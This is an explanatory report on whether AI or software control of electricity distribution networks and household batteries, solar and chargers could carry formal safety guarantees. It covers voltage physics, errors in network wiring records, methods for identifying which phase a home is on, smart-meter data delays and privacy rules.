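# Guaranteed-safe control of electricity distribution networks and household energy devices

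## What is a distribution network, and what would a safety guarantee for one require?

A distribution network is the part of an electricity system that carries power from the high-voltage transmission grid to homes and businesses. Transmission lines typically run at more than 100,000 volts (100 kV), because carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and so loses less energy as heat. A transformer at a substation lowers the voltage to a medium level, such as 11 or 22 kV. Circuits called feeders carry power at that voltage from the substation to a series of small local transformers, on poles or in street cabinets, which lower it to about 230/400 V in Europe and Australia. The low-voltage network covers the last few hundred metres to the houses. Most feeders are radial, meaning that they branch like a tree and contain no loops.

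iMOVE Australia's *Victoria whole distribution network architecture via synthetic models* (2026) describes an urban feeder in Sunbury, on the edge of Melbourne. It runs at 22 kV over 19.8 km and supplies 3,181 customers, nine in ten of them households, through 48 local transformers, or about 66 customers to a transformer. A whole company has hundreds of such feeders. Energex's *About our network* lists 276 substations and more than 52,500 local transformers for about 1.6 million customers in south-east Queensland.

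For most of a century, power on these wires flowed one way, and network companies kept them safe by building them thick enough for the highest demand of the year. Now rooftop solar, home batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps can push power back up the feeder or draw several times what a house used to draw, and software can switch thousands of them together. A proof that such software will keep the wires within their limits would depend on well-understood physics and on facts about particular streets that are often poorly known.

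### Phases, reactive power and voltage

Power reaches the local transformer as three alternating voltages, called phases, each a third of a cycle behind the last. A fourth wire, the neutral, carries the return current. If the three phases carry equal loads, their return currents cancel and the neutral carries almost nothing. But many homes connect to only one phase, and homes use different amounts of power, so the phases of a low-voltage network are usually unequal. *Emerging approaches in distribution network optimization* (Geth, 2026), a tutorial on Australian networks, shows a feeder on which one phase breaks its voltage limit while the other two stay within theirs, a violation that an average over the three would hide.

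Two kinds of power flow in these wires. Active power, P, delivers the energy that customers use and are billed for. Reactive power, Q, moves back and forth between the supply and the magnetic or electric fields in equipment. It delivers no net energy, but it uses some of the wire's current capacity and shifts the voltage. An inverter, the electronics that connect a solar system or battery to the network, can produce or absorb reactive power on command. Engineers express voltages as a fraction of the nominal value, "per unit", so 1.05 per unit on a 230 V supply is 241.5 V.

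How far the voltage moves along a wire follows from Ohm's law. Let V be the voltage at the home and let the wire have resistance R and reactance X, the opposition to alternating current that comes from its magnetic field. A load drawing P and Q takes a current of (P − jQ)/V, where j, the square root of minus one, keeps track of the part of the current that is out of step with the voltage. Multiply by the wire's impedance, R + jX, and the drop comes out as

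(RP + XQ)/V + j(XP − RQ)/V.

The second term mostly turns the angle of the voltage and hardly alters its size, so for ordinary purposes the change in voltage is

**ΔV ≈ (RP + XQ)/V.**

Suppose a home exports 5 kW through a single-phase connection with a resistance of 0.3 ohms, out and back, and a reactance of 0.1 ohms (values chosen for illustration). P is now negative, so the voltage at the home rises by 0.3 × 5,000 / 230, about 6.5 V, or 2.8%. If the inverter absorbs 2 kilovars of reactive power, it lowers the voltage by 0.1 × 2,000 / 230, less than 1 V. The effects of neighbours' exports and consumption add up along the shared wire, so the last house on the line tends to have the highest voltage at noon and the lowest in the evening.

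On a high-voltage transmission line, the reactance X is several times the resistance R, so active power mainly affects the voltage angle, reactive power mainly affects the voltage magnitude, and operators can control the two almost separately. In low-voltage cables, R is usually larger than X. The active power that households want to buy and sell therefore changes the voltage magnitude directly, and reactive power has only a weak effect in correcting it.

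The formula describes one pair of wires. A real four-wire line needs a matrix in place of each number, because current in one wire induces voltage in the others. Geth counts 96 real parameters (2 × 3 × 16) for a single section. The neutral wire's connections to earth are never perfect, so it has a voltage of its own, and Geth warns that models that ignore this voltage seriously underestimate voltage problems.

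### The devices, and how many of them anyone controls

A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small generator, battery or controllable load on a distribution network. An aggregator is a company that controls many customers' devices together and sells their combined response. A virtual power plant (VPP) is a group of DERs that operates as if it were one power station.

Australia's prime minister and energy minister, Albanese and Bowen, claim in *Half a million cheaper home batteries bringing down bills for Australian homes* that the country has the world's highest uptake of rooftop solar, with panels on more than one household in three. Geth puts the share at about 40% of homes. The ministers also report that more than 500,000 home batteries have been installed under a federal subsidy that began in July 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, 111,000 batteries with a total capacity of 3.6 gigawatt-hours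 received approval, and households and small businesses added 1.0 gigawatt of solar, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Consumer energy resources* (2026). The average new solar system was 10.5 kW, twice the export in the example above.

Central control has not kept pace. All batteries under the federal subsidy must be able to join a VPP, yet Energy Consumers Australia (2026) finds that only 4% to 10% of battery owners take part in one. In June, RenewEconomy (2026) counted about 600,000 homes with storage and put the share in a VPP near 10%, which would be about 60,000 homes. In its 2024 plan, the market operator predicted coordination of about 42% of household resources, according to Jones (2026) in *Low virtual power plant uptake*. Geth estimates that fewer than 5% of the country's more than four million rooftop solar inverters are controllable.

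These shares matter for a proof because software that commands one battery in ten must treat the other nine as part of its surroundings, which it doesn't control and which respond to prices. When the AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity market rules, decided to let VPPs compete directly with power stations, it noted that the market had no mechanism to predict how such resources would react to daily price movements. PV Tech's *Virtual power plants in Australia to compete with large-scale generators from 2027* gives May 2027 as the start date.

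### Why transmission methods do not simply carry over

Size is the first obstacle to running distribution networks with the kind of mathematical models that grid operators have used on transmission systems for decades. Geth, in *Dynamic operating envelopes*, a 2026 talk on Australian experience, gives about 14.5 million objects and 30 million electrical nodes for one distribution data set. He doesn't name the network, but his tutorial captions the same figures "2.5x Texas", so it may belong to Energy Queensland, the state-owned parent of Energex, which serves 2.3 million customers across 1.7 million square kilometres, according to Esri Australia's *Inside the world's largest and most complex GIS project*. This identification rests only on the area.

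A public research model of the transmission grid in Australia's eastern and southern states has 912 nodes. The two counts are not quite comparable, because Geth counts each conductor at a location as a separate node, so a four-wire junction counts as four. Even after tripling the transmission count to allow for its three phases, the distribution count is still about ten thousand times as large.

| | Transmission | Distribution |
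|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Hundreds to thousands in a typical model | About 30 million in the data set Geth describes |
| Measurement | Readings from most substations every few seconds | Good at the substation, sparse beyond the local transformer |
| Records | Operators check the model against readings continually | "No single source of truth", in Geth's words |
| Balance between phases | Close enough that one phase can stand for three | Often poor; each phase and the neutral need their own equations |
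| Ownership of devices | A few large companies with contracts and control rooms | Millions of households |

Computing power is the smallest of these difficulties. Geth considers physics-based models of whole distribution networks feasible today, but says that building them from the companies' mapping systems is very hard and that existing software has big gaps.

### The three parts of a guarantee

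The kind of guarantee discussed here comes from AI safety research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful automated system is safe, because a test covers only the situations the testers thought of or happened to meet. The paper proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it fails to. Under the paper's definition, the world model must cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

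Each component is graded by level. World models run from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in training data, through models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to verified abstractions of physical law (level 4) and specifications that hold in every possible world (level 5). Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10 and count as strong only from level 8, where one can say how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked. One system can mix levels, and a system for a feeder would need to, because circuit laws belong near the top of the scale and human behaviour does not. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, in which the modeller names a set of possible behaviours, assigns no probabilities within it, and requires the proof to hold for every member.

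"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al.) gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first two are that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both hold for a feeder. The third is that if any AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, good enough models must exist. This helps much less for a feeder, because the missing knowledge consists of mundane facts, such as which phase an electrician connected a particular house to decades ago. Circuit theory can't supply those facts, and the paper concedes in a footnote that even perfect physics does not supply the initial conditions.

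Electricity was an early candidate for showing that the approach works. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme around the approach, and the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), put "balancing electricity grids" first among possible demonstrations. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave the commercial reason, which was that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3. According to the same document, ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years.

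The programme has since changed focus. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that paying a team to train specialised ones no longer made sense, and named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. ARIA says on the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it will not hold the planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications, though first-round projects will run to completion. SAGEflex, an Oxford project on household flexibility, belongs to that applications strand. Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its current thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The thesis moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, makes cybersecurity the initial focus and ends the programme at the close of 2027. It still includes grid balancing as an example of what might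 follow.

Balancing a grid means matching total supply to total demand across a country, second by second. Keeping a feeder safe is a different task. A thousand batteries discharging on request may balance the grid perfectly and still overload the cable in one street, a risk Geth raises about virtual power plants (VPPs). His own house has an 80-amp connection, and a 10 kW battery would use about 43 amps of it.

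### A sample specification for one street

For a low-voltage network behind one local transformer, over one day in 288 five-minute steps, a specification might read:

- **Voltage:** at every customer's connection, the voltage between phase and neutral stays between 0.94 and 1.10 per unit (216 to 253 V, the band that Britain and Australia use).
- **Thermal limits:** the current in every wire, neutral included, stays below that wire's rating, and the transformer's load stays below its own.
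- **Permitted risk:** for every pattern of household behaviour in a stated set H, the probability that any limit breaks at any step of the day is at most δ = 0.001.

In symbols, the last clause requires that the maximum over h in H of Pr(a violation at some step t ≤ 288, given h) be no greater than δ. A rule that allowed violations in 0.1% of steps would be weaker, since it would tolerate one short breach every three or four days on every street. Setting δ at 0.001 permits a given street one bad day in almost three years, but across Energex's 52,500 transformers it permits about 52 bad streets every day. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle such numbers by deliberation, and an engineer has no technical ground for choosing 0.001 over 0.0001.

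A controller could meet much of this list by forbidding all solar export and all car charging. A usable specification therefore also needs a clause on service, setting a minimum amount of power that each home may always draw or send out. Dynamic operating envelopes, which are import and export limits that the network company recalculates through the day, are one way to provide this.

### What the proof would rest on

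A proof that a controller meets this specification is a proof about the model. If the model differs from the real network, the proof remains valid, but the network may still violate the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a controller proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is 97.2% over the 288 steps of a day, below the 99.9% that the specification requires. Reaching 99.9% would require an ε of about 3.5 in a million, and that would leave no allowance for any other cause of failure.

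Errors in a distribution network also persist from one five-minute interval to the next. If the records place a house on the wrong phase, they are wrong all day and all year. Suppose each of the 66 homes behind a Sunbury transformer has a 99% chance of a correct phase record, independently of the rest. The chance that all 66 records are correct is then 0.99^66, or about 52%.

The first assumption to check in any claimed guarantee is that the wiring in the model, including the phases, cable impedances and neutral earthing, matches the installed wiring. A second assumption concerns the present voltages and flows, which the controller needs but mostly has to estimate. Proofs often also take the voltage at the top of the feeder as given, although the grid above sets it and can disturb it. Simplified power-flow equations may leave out the unbalance between phases that causes problems.

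The model also assumes that inverters have certain settings and obey certain commands, and that households stay within the set H. It relies on a list of installed devices, which goes out of date quickly. At the end of March 2026, the Clean Energy Regulator had approved 83,000 battery installations for the quarter just finished. That figure rose to 122,000 as the paperwork cleared, so the first count had left out almost a third of the quarter's installations. A probability such as δ also usually depends on households acting more or less independently, and a common price signal or software update can remove that independence.

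## Do network companies know how their low-voltage networks are wired?

Network companies often do not know how each house is connected. They know where their transformers are and roughly where their cables run, because their crews have to find them. They have had much less need to know which of several parallel cables supplies a particular house, and on which phase, because the house gets power either way. But a proof about the voltages in a street depends on both facts.

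One of the few careful checks was done in Milton Keynes, north of London. National Grid Electricity Distribution, which runs the local wires, had surveyors establish the phase of 8,790 customers behind 46 transformers. *Smart Meter Innovations & Test Network (SMITN) Closedown Report* (Urquhart, Psarra and colleagues, 2023) describes the project. Earlier projects had tested their algorithms against company records known to contain mistakes, and SMITN's first aim was to get more accurate data to test against.

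### What goes wrong in the records

Some errors date from the day of connection and others arise later. *Phase topology identification in low-voltage distribution networks* (García, Mora-Merchán and colleagues, 2022) lists mistakes at registration, unreported changes, rearrangements after faults or maintenance, and old networks that were never documented. Before SMITN began, National Grid had found wrong feeder records even in new housing estates, where the database held the planned connections and nobody had corrected it when the electricians departed from the plan.

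| Error | How it arises | What SMITN found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transformer | Neighbours on one street can belong to different transformers | "Not uncommon"; no rate given |
| Wrong feeder | Parallel cables in one street; older maps omit the service cable to each house | Errors on most feeders, many from swapped feeder numbers |
| Wrong or missing phase | Never noted, or noted only as text on a drawing | About 25% of properties had a phase on record; 52% of those records matched the survey |
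| Wrong switch state | Crews re-route supply and the record stays as it was | Not measured |
| Wrong cable type or impedance | Old or inconsistent maps; undocumented replacements | Not measured |
| Unregistered device | Nobody tells the network company | Suspected solar systems confirmed from satellite and street images; no rate given |

The 52% figure is startling, given that a random guess among three phases would be right a third of the time. But it may overstate how wrong the map is. If the map and the survey number the phases differently at a transformer, so that the map's phases 1, 2 and 3 are the survey's 2, 3 and 1, every label there disagrees even though the map groups the homes correctly. The voltages depend on the grouping. Psarra, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Identification Report*, call the figure an apparent anomaly and ask for a separate check of the map data.

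Cable impedance has had the least checking, although a 20% error in a wire's resistance causes a 20% error in the calculated voltage rise along it. Resistance also changes with temperature, by about 0.4% per degree for copper or aluminium. Distance on the map can be a poor guide to impedance. *K-Means Clustering and Linear Regression for User Phase Identification* (2025), from the University of Wollongong and the software company Gridsight, describes two Australian homes on one phase where the home nearer the transformer has the higher impedance, because a long, thin service cable joins it to the street. National Grid's older records mostly omit service cables.

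Solar systems are fairly easy to find because they export power. In the SMITN area, 94% of known installations had non-zero export readings. Electric vehicles are harder to find. The project's best classifier, which used monthly consumption, kept false positives just below 10%, but only 4% of customers had any solar system, vehicle charger or similar device on record, so the false positives would outnumber the real chargers. Some of the "false" positives may also be chargers that nobody registered, and the project had no list of homes known not to have one.

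### Ten homes on one phase

In this report's own example, ten homes at the end of a cable each export 5 kW, and each conductor of the cable has a resistance of 0.025 ohms. If all ten connect to the same phase, the current is 50,000 / 230, or 217 amps. It flows along the phase wire and returns through the neutral, so the total resistance is 0.05 ohms and the voltage at the homes rises by 217 × 0.05, about 10.9 V.

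If the same 50 kW is spread evenly over three phases, each phase wire carries 72 amps, the neutral carries no current, and the voltage rise is 72 × 0.025, or about 1.8 V. That is a sixth of the single-phase rise, because a third of the current flows through half the resistance.

If the voltage at the transformer is 245 V, the voltage at the homes is about 256 V in the first case, which is above the 253 V limit, and about 247 V in the second. A model that assumes the ten homes are evenly spread would pass its safety check even though the real voltage on the street exceeded the limit, and any export allowance calculated from that model would contain the same error.

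The calculation leaves out reactance and the mutual coupling between wires, assumes that every home is at the far end and consumes no electricity, and computes the current at 230 V. Using the actual voltage reduces the larger rise to about 9.8 V, which is still above the limit. Ten homes can't be divided equally among three phases, and a split of four, three and three gives a rise of about 2.7 V on the phase with four homes.

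### Reading the phase from voltages

A technician can find out how a network is wired by injecting a signal at the transformer and testing for it at each house, but this is slow, and some residents are out or refuse entry. Most researchers therefore try to infer the wiring from smart-meter data.

When someone plugs in a car, the voltage dips for every home on the same phase of that cable and barely moves on the other two. Homes on one phase therefore share a pattern of small dips and rises. Where a transformer has its own voltage monitor, Psarra and colleagues used the pattern like this:

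1. Discard impossible readings (anything below 200 V).
2. Shift a meter's readings in time if its clock disagrees with the monitor's.
3. Replace each voltage with its change since the previous reading, v(t+1) − v(t), which brings out sudden events.
4. Calculate the correlation between the home's changes and those on each of the transformer's three phases. A value of 1 means that they move in perfect proportion, 0 that they show no linear relation.
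5. Assign the home to the phase with the highest correlation.

The answer agreed with the survey for 1,116 of 1,347 meters, or 83%.

Most transformers have no monitor. The alternative is clustering, which correlates every meter with every other and treats 1 minus the correlation as a distance. Each meter starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until three remain. The groups have no names, so the team named each one after the most common survey label in it. This method labelled 1,076 of the same 1,347 meters correctly, or 80%.

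Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Of the 35 transformers with usable data, four had every meter grouped correctly, while another had only 24 of 69. Wrong customer lists explain part of this, because a home that belongs to a neighbouring transformer has no correct group to join. Finding a home's feeder generally requires knowing its phase first, so Urquhart and colleagues expect to repeat the process several times, using each record to correct the other.

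The averaging interval matters most when the data cover a short period. With months of readings, the monitored method was 83% accurate with either one-minute or half-hourly averages. With six hours of data at one transformer, accuracy was 98.5% using one-minute averages but 79% using half-hourly ones. Clustering was more sensitive to the interval. Its mean accuracy per transformer fell from 78% to 71% with half-hourly data, even when the team used all of it. Part of the loss arises because the meters start each half-hour at an arbitrary moment, so supposedly simultaneous averages cover different minutes. Accuracy improved when the team built half-hourly averages from one-minute data, which aligned them better. Actual clock errors were rarer, affecting 56 of 1,810 meters.

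About 47% of customers had a smart meter, but fewer than half of those meters accepted the command to record one-minute voltages, which left usable data for about 20% of customers. Legal limits on access to household data further restrict the data available. Among the groups it had, SMITN found no clear trend in results with the number of meters, and some groups of six had good results.

The Wollongong study directly tested how meter coverage affects accuracy, using a real network of 28 customers in New South Wales. Twenty-one had smart meters, which measured 35 phases in total because some homes use all three. Clustering on 11 months of night-time voltages assigned all 35 correctly. The researchers then deleted meters at random, ten times at each level of coverage. With half the customers metered, accuracy averaged 86% and ranged from 71% to 100%. With a quarter metered, it averaged 88%,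 with a low of 67%. Only seven metered homes remained at that level, so a single error changed the score a lot, and the higher average doesn't show that accuracy improved. One month of data gave poorer results than the full 11.

### Switches, feeders and summer sun

Phase is the easiest of the three connections to recover. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Topology Correction in Low Voltage Networks with DERs*, Liu, Timmerman and colleagues (2025), from Delft University of Technology and the Dutch network company Alliander, try to recover the switch positions first, then each home's feeder, then its phase.

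A classifier can infer the switch positions after being trained on voltages from periods when the positions were known. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many meters report. With five switches, one standard classifier was right 57% of the time when two meters on each feeder reported, and 99% of the time when all 49 homes on each feeder did.

The method is weak at identifying feeders. Without reliable records, and with homes spread over three phases as in a real street, it assigned between 24% and 67% of customers to the right feeder, depending on the layout. Voltage differences between phases mask those between feeders, and homes close to the transformer have nearly the same voltage whichever cable supplies them. If half the customers' feeders are already known for certain, accuracy rises to between 82% and 99%. The final version of the paper, *A data-driven approach for topology correction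 in low voltage distribution networks* (Liu, Timmerman and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes the method as a way of correcting an existing topology rather than reconstructing one from nothing.

Solar panels make the phase step less accurate, because a passing cloud moves the voltage on all three phases together. On one long, branched feeder with panels on every roof, summer accuracy was 89% with one home at each connection point and 72% with several. Keeping only the hours with little solar output raised both above 97%. On a shorter feeder of single-phase homes, however, the same filter lowered summer accuracy from 88% to 72%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that such filtering consistently lifts accuracy above 95%. A company would therefore have to test the filter on its own feeders.

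### Matching energy totals

Many meters do not store voltages in a usable form, but nearly all store energy, for billing. García and colleagues set out the basic equation. In any interval, the energy that a transformer delivers on one phase equals the sum of what the customers on that phase used, plus whatever nobody metered:

**F = XC + E**

F holds the transformer's readings for the three phases over time, C holds each customer's consumption, and E holds the unmetered remainder, including losses. The unknown matrix X has a column for each customer, with a 1 in the row for that customer's phase and 0 in the other two. Given enough intervals, a regression can find the X that makes the totals balance.

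E includes the effects of customers without smart meters, theft, losses and faulty meters, and as it grows, many different assignments fit about equally well. García and colleagues therefore match changes in consumption instead of totals. If a home's consumption jumps by 3 kWh and only phase S at the transformer jumps with it, the home is probably on phase S, whatever its unmetered neighbours consume. The method uses each such jump to update the probability of each phase by Bayes' rule. It then subtracts the customers whose phases are most certain from their phase's total, which makes the remaining customers' phases easier to identify. García and colleagues claim accuracy above 97% in almost all cases on a real network, regardless of the share of customers with smart meters.

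Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A siamese neural network model for phase identification in distribution networks* that subtracting a home from the wrong phase corrupts that phase's total for every home still to be assigned. They instead train a neural network to judge whether a household's load and a transformer phase belong together. It needs no labelled data, because they divide customers at random into three groups and add up each group's load to make an artificial transformer phase whose members they know. In simulation, with under 20 days of data, accuracy exceeded 90% with perfect measurements and 83% with measurement errors. For a proof, the probabilities in García's method may be more useful than a few extra percentage points of accuracy, because a model can include "80% phase S" as an uncertainty, provided that such homes really are on phase S about 80% of the time.

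### State estimation with unknown phases

The third approach uses the physics of the whole circuit. State estimation looks for the set of voltages that best explains all the measurements at once. Write z for the measurements, σ for their expected errors, v for the unknown voltages and x for the phase assignments, with x(p,n) equal to 1 if home n is on phase p and 0 otherwise. The task is to

**minimise Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(v, x)]² / σᵢ², with exactly one phase for each single-phase home,**

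where h is the circuit model's prediction of each measurement. Sixty homes have 3⁶⁰ possible assignments, about 4 × 10²⁸, so nobody can try them all. Integer-programming software works by ruling out whole families of assignments, once it can show that no member of the family could beat the best fit found so far. Published versions usually simplify the equations to make this manageable. One that García and colleagues review picks the phases that minimise the gap between estimated and measured power at the transformer. The price of using the physics is that h contains the cable impedances, so an error in those can pass for an error in phase.

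Castin, Bahmanyar and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Topological Errors in Distribution Networks Using State Estimation Residual Patterns*, use a simpler method with RESA, the network company in Liège, Belgium. They assume the recorded wiring is correct, estimate the voltage at each meter and check the residuals. A residual is the gap between the measured and estimated voltage, divided by its expected error, and values above 3 are suspicious. A single high value among low ones suggests a wrong phase or a faulty meter, while several in a row along a street suggest that the cable is mapped incorrectly. In one case, two meters had residuals of 5 and 6.9, which fell to 0.1 and 0.4 when part of the feeder was moved to a neighbouring one in the model.

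In another of their cases, a meter at the end of a feeder read 14 V lower than those before it at noon in summer, when solar export should have raised its voltage. In the analysis, removing the meter lowered the residuals, which supported the explanation that its data were bad. Assigning it to another feeder also lowered them, and Castin and colleagues took this as confirmation that the map was wrong. A better fit alone could not decide between the two explanations. The voltage curves favour an error in the map, but the paper does not report a site visit to check.

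### Did anyone check the truth on site?

Of the voltage studies above, only SMITN compared its answers with a survey of the houses. The Wollongong researchers treated the network company's software as correct, and where it couldn't confirm one customer's phase, they assumed that their own method was right. Given what SMITN found in National Grid's map, company records may not be a reliable check. In the Wollongong study, though, the records and the voltages agreed on 34 phases out of 34, which would be unlikely if either were badly wrong, so this small network was probably well documented. In the Delft topology work, the correct answers are known because the researchers calculated the voltages by feeding Dutch meter data into a power-flow model, but such a model leaves out faults that real networks have.

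*Smart Meters Phase Identification for Topology Verification* (Théate, Duchesne and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project with RESA in which under 20% of customers had smart meters. There was no ground truth, so the researchers judged the results by eye. Some corrections look convincing, such as one for a meter whose correlation was 0.66 with its recorded feeder and 0.99 with a neighbouring one. The algorithm also flagged, probably wrongly, a meter at the far end of a forked cable on a street with only one feeder.

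SMITN's survey itself gave wrong phase labels at a group of transformers. The handheld device compares each home with a reference phase and assumes that the phases peak in the usual order, 1-2-3. At these transformers the order was reversed, apparently because two conductors had been crossed somewhere on the 11 kV line above. At one of them, the algorithm matched the survey for only 1 meter in 39, although it had grouped the homes by phase almost perfectly. For six such transformers, Psarra and colleagues tried all six ways of renaming the phases and kept the one that agreed best with the algorithm. That favours the algorithm, and the project's closing report says that no simple renaming can repair these labels. However, leaving out the six transformers makes little difference, giving 936 correct out of 1,129, which is still 83% (the author's arithmetic from the published results). There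 is less evidence on feeders, because the survey confirmed the feeder of only 125 customers.

Even if a method really does reach 97% accuracy, it assigns an average of 1.8 homes to the wrong phase on a feeder of 60. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. At SMITN's 83%, about ten homes are wrong. For a 99.9% chance of a fully correct feeder, the error rate per home would have to be about 1 in 60,000, which is far too low to demonstrate with a sample of 1,347 meters.

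Most single errors do little harm. One misplaced home in the ten-home example shifts the voltage by a volt or so, and a safety margin can absorb that. Swapped feeder numbers, crossed conductors and wrong customer lists are more serious because each affects many homes at once, which the independence assumption leaves out. A company could have 97% of its records right and still have a few streets where the model is badly wrong, and the average accuracy doesn't show which streets those are. A proof could allow for this by assuming that every unconfirmed home might be on any phase, but the company would then need to know which homes have been confirmed. When SMITN closed, National Grid had not yet decided how to store the algorithms' results separately from old records and from phases checked in the field.

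## What can be measured in a low-voltage network, and how quickly?

An engineer with a correct wiring record can calculate how the voltages in a street respond to a change in load. A controller also needs the voltages or loads at the moment it acts. Below the local transformer, most of that information comes from household meters. These meters are used mainly for billing, and a reading that arrives the next day is soon enough for that.

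### From the meter to the control room

A British smart meter records the energy that the home draws in each half-hour and, according to a UK government review, can store at least 13 months of these readings. It also records the average voltage over each half-hour, unless the network company sets a shorter period. The UK government's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025* explains that a communications hub beside the meter links it to the secure network of the Data Communications Company (DCC). The DCC holds no consumption readings. The network company sends a request through the DCC's network, and the meter sends the data back by the same route.

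In SMITN, a trial in Milton Keynes, Urquhart and colleagues found that one request returns up to 4,320 voltage records per meter, enough for three days of one-minute averages or 90 days of half-hourly ones. The team asked 4,140 meters for half-hourly voltages from May to August 2022, and about 2,200 (53%) responded. Managers had to approve some requests because of the risk of overloading the system. The team suggests collecting one-minute voltages one area at a time and then returning the meters to their default setting.

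Consumption readings take longer because of privacy rules. According to National Grid's *Smart Meter Data Privacy Plan* (2024), the company removes the household's identity from each reading on receipt, combines the readings into group totals within one to two days, and deletes the individual readings.

Since 1 July 2026, AEMC's *Accelerating Smart Meter Deployment* (2024) has required the company responsible for a meter in Australia to give the local network company voltage, current and the phase angle between them free of charge. Network companies previously had to buy these data, often for much more than they cost to supply. The draft *Basic Power Quality Data Procedure* from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) requires delivery at least once a day, so a reading could be about 24 hours old on arrival. Its worked examples use five-minute steps. The sender must attach the right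 connection and meter numbers and may leave gaps, but may not estimate missing values or edit recorded ones. This is useful for a proof because nobody can mistake an estimate for a measurement. AEMO (2026) published the final procedure in February.

AEMO's *IDX*, a note on the exchange platform, says that the sender of the data gets no formal receipt, only the web server's standard "OK", and that messages can wait in a queue for up to five business days.

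Meters can report much faster than this inside the home. British households see real-time figures on a display (DESNZ, *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026*, 2026). Current Dutch meters send power and voltage readings every second to a socket on the meter, where the household can plug in any device, while the network company typically collects quarter-hourly energy readings once a day. The city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, records consumption every 15 minutes. Even if delivered instantly, a 15-minute reading includes consumption from up to 15 minutes earlier.

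| What happens | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| A cloud shades the panels, or a car charger starts | Seconds |
| An inverter responds to the voltage it measures | Seconds |
| A substation transformer changes its voltage setting | Typically half a minute to two minutes |
| An Australian network company receives voltage, current and phase angle | Up to about a day, in five-minute steps |
| A Dutch network company receives quarter-hourly energy | Usually the next day |
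| National Grid has a group's half-hourly consumption total | One to two days |

A controller that waits for these data can set the next day's limits or correct the model, but it can't respond in time when a passing cloud changes solar output. *Three themes to maximise the GB smart meter system*, by Calisen, a British metering company with a commercial interest in the subject, calls for faster access to voltage readings so that network companies can adjust voltages and anticipate failures.

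### What a half-hourly average hides

Suppose a home draws 0.5 kW throughout a half-hour, and an electric shower adds 9 kW for six minutes of it. The half-hour average is (6 × 9.5 + 24 × 0.5) / 30, or 2.3 kW. If the home's connection has a resistance of 0.3 ohms and the voltage at the street end stays at 226 V, about 41 amps flow during the shower and the voltage in the home falls by 12 V to about 214 V, below the 216 V limit. The average current over the half-hour is only 10 amps and the average voltage is 223 V, so both half-hourly records look normal. Because the heat in the cable depends on the square of the current, it is about three and a half times what a steady 10 amps would produce.

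Shorter intervals help, but the result depends on when they start. If the six-minute shower covers a whole five-minute interval, that interval averages 214 V and counts as a violation. If the shower is split equally between two intervals, each averages about 218 V and neither counts as a violation. A safety specification therefore has to state the averaging period as well as the limit, and a record averaged over longer periods can't show that a home met the specification.

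Another weakness of energy readings is that they are consistent with many different voltages. The ten exporting homes in the earlier example would produce the same energy readings whether they were all on one phase or spread across three, despite the sixfold difference in voltage rise. Similarly, if the substation raises the voltage at the top of the feeder by 2.5%, every home's voltage goes up by nearly 6 V, but the energy readings hardly change.

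### What load data reveal, and who may see them

A kettle, an oven and a car charger each draw power in a recognisable pattern. Frequent readings can therefore show when people get up, cook, go out and go on holiday, and which large appliances they own. Half-hourly readings make individual appliances harder to identify but still show the household's routine.

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a US federal appeals court held that the city's collection of 15-minute smart-meter readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the data revealed what happened inside the home. The court found the search reasonable because the utility collected the data to run its network and not to prosecute anyone. It warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change that conclusion. The Fourth Amendment restrains government bodies, so the decision doesn't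 directly bind privately owned utilities, but a city that collected one-minute load data for voltage control would take a legal risk.

Condition 10A of the British network companies' licence bars them from processing a household's consumption over periods shorter than a month unless the regulator, Ofgem, approves a plan that stops the data from being traceable to the household. National Grid meets this condition by combining the consumption of at least three homes. It still treats those totals as personal data and limits access to them. Since Ofgem decided in 2023 that aggregated consumption should be open by default, the company also publishes totals, but only for groups of five or more homes. Another network company, SSEN, handles over 170 million readings a day to publish similar totals, according to Enlit World's *GB's SSEN gives access to smart meter half-hourly consumption datasets*.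 The licence condition doesn't cover voltage and export readings, because the industry classes them as operational data.

The British arrangements are under review. In April 2026 the energy department and the regulator announced a study of central stores for smart-meter data. In Ofgem's *Joint Open Letter Wider Access to Smart Metering Data* (2026) they asked companies to consider pausing their own projects in the meantime. The department has since finished the study, and Ofgem (2026) posted a link to the outcome in July. The aim is to let third parties see consenting customers' past readings, which would help planners and aggregators more than control-room operators.

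EU Directive 2019/944 gives customers the right to access their validated past consumption data and near-real-time meter readings, and to share them with others. A 2023 regulation sets common procedures for this access. Each country decides how network companies handle the data, within general data-protection law. The EU sets no minimum group size like the British three or five.

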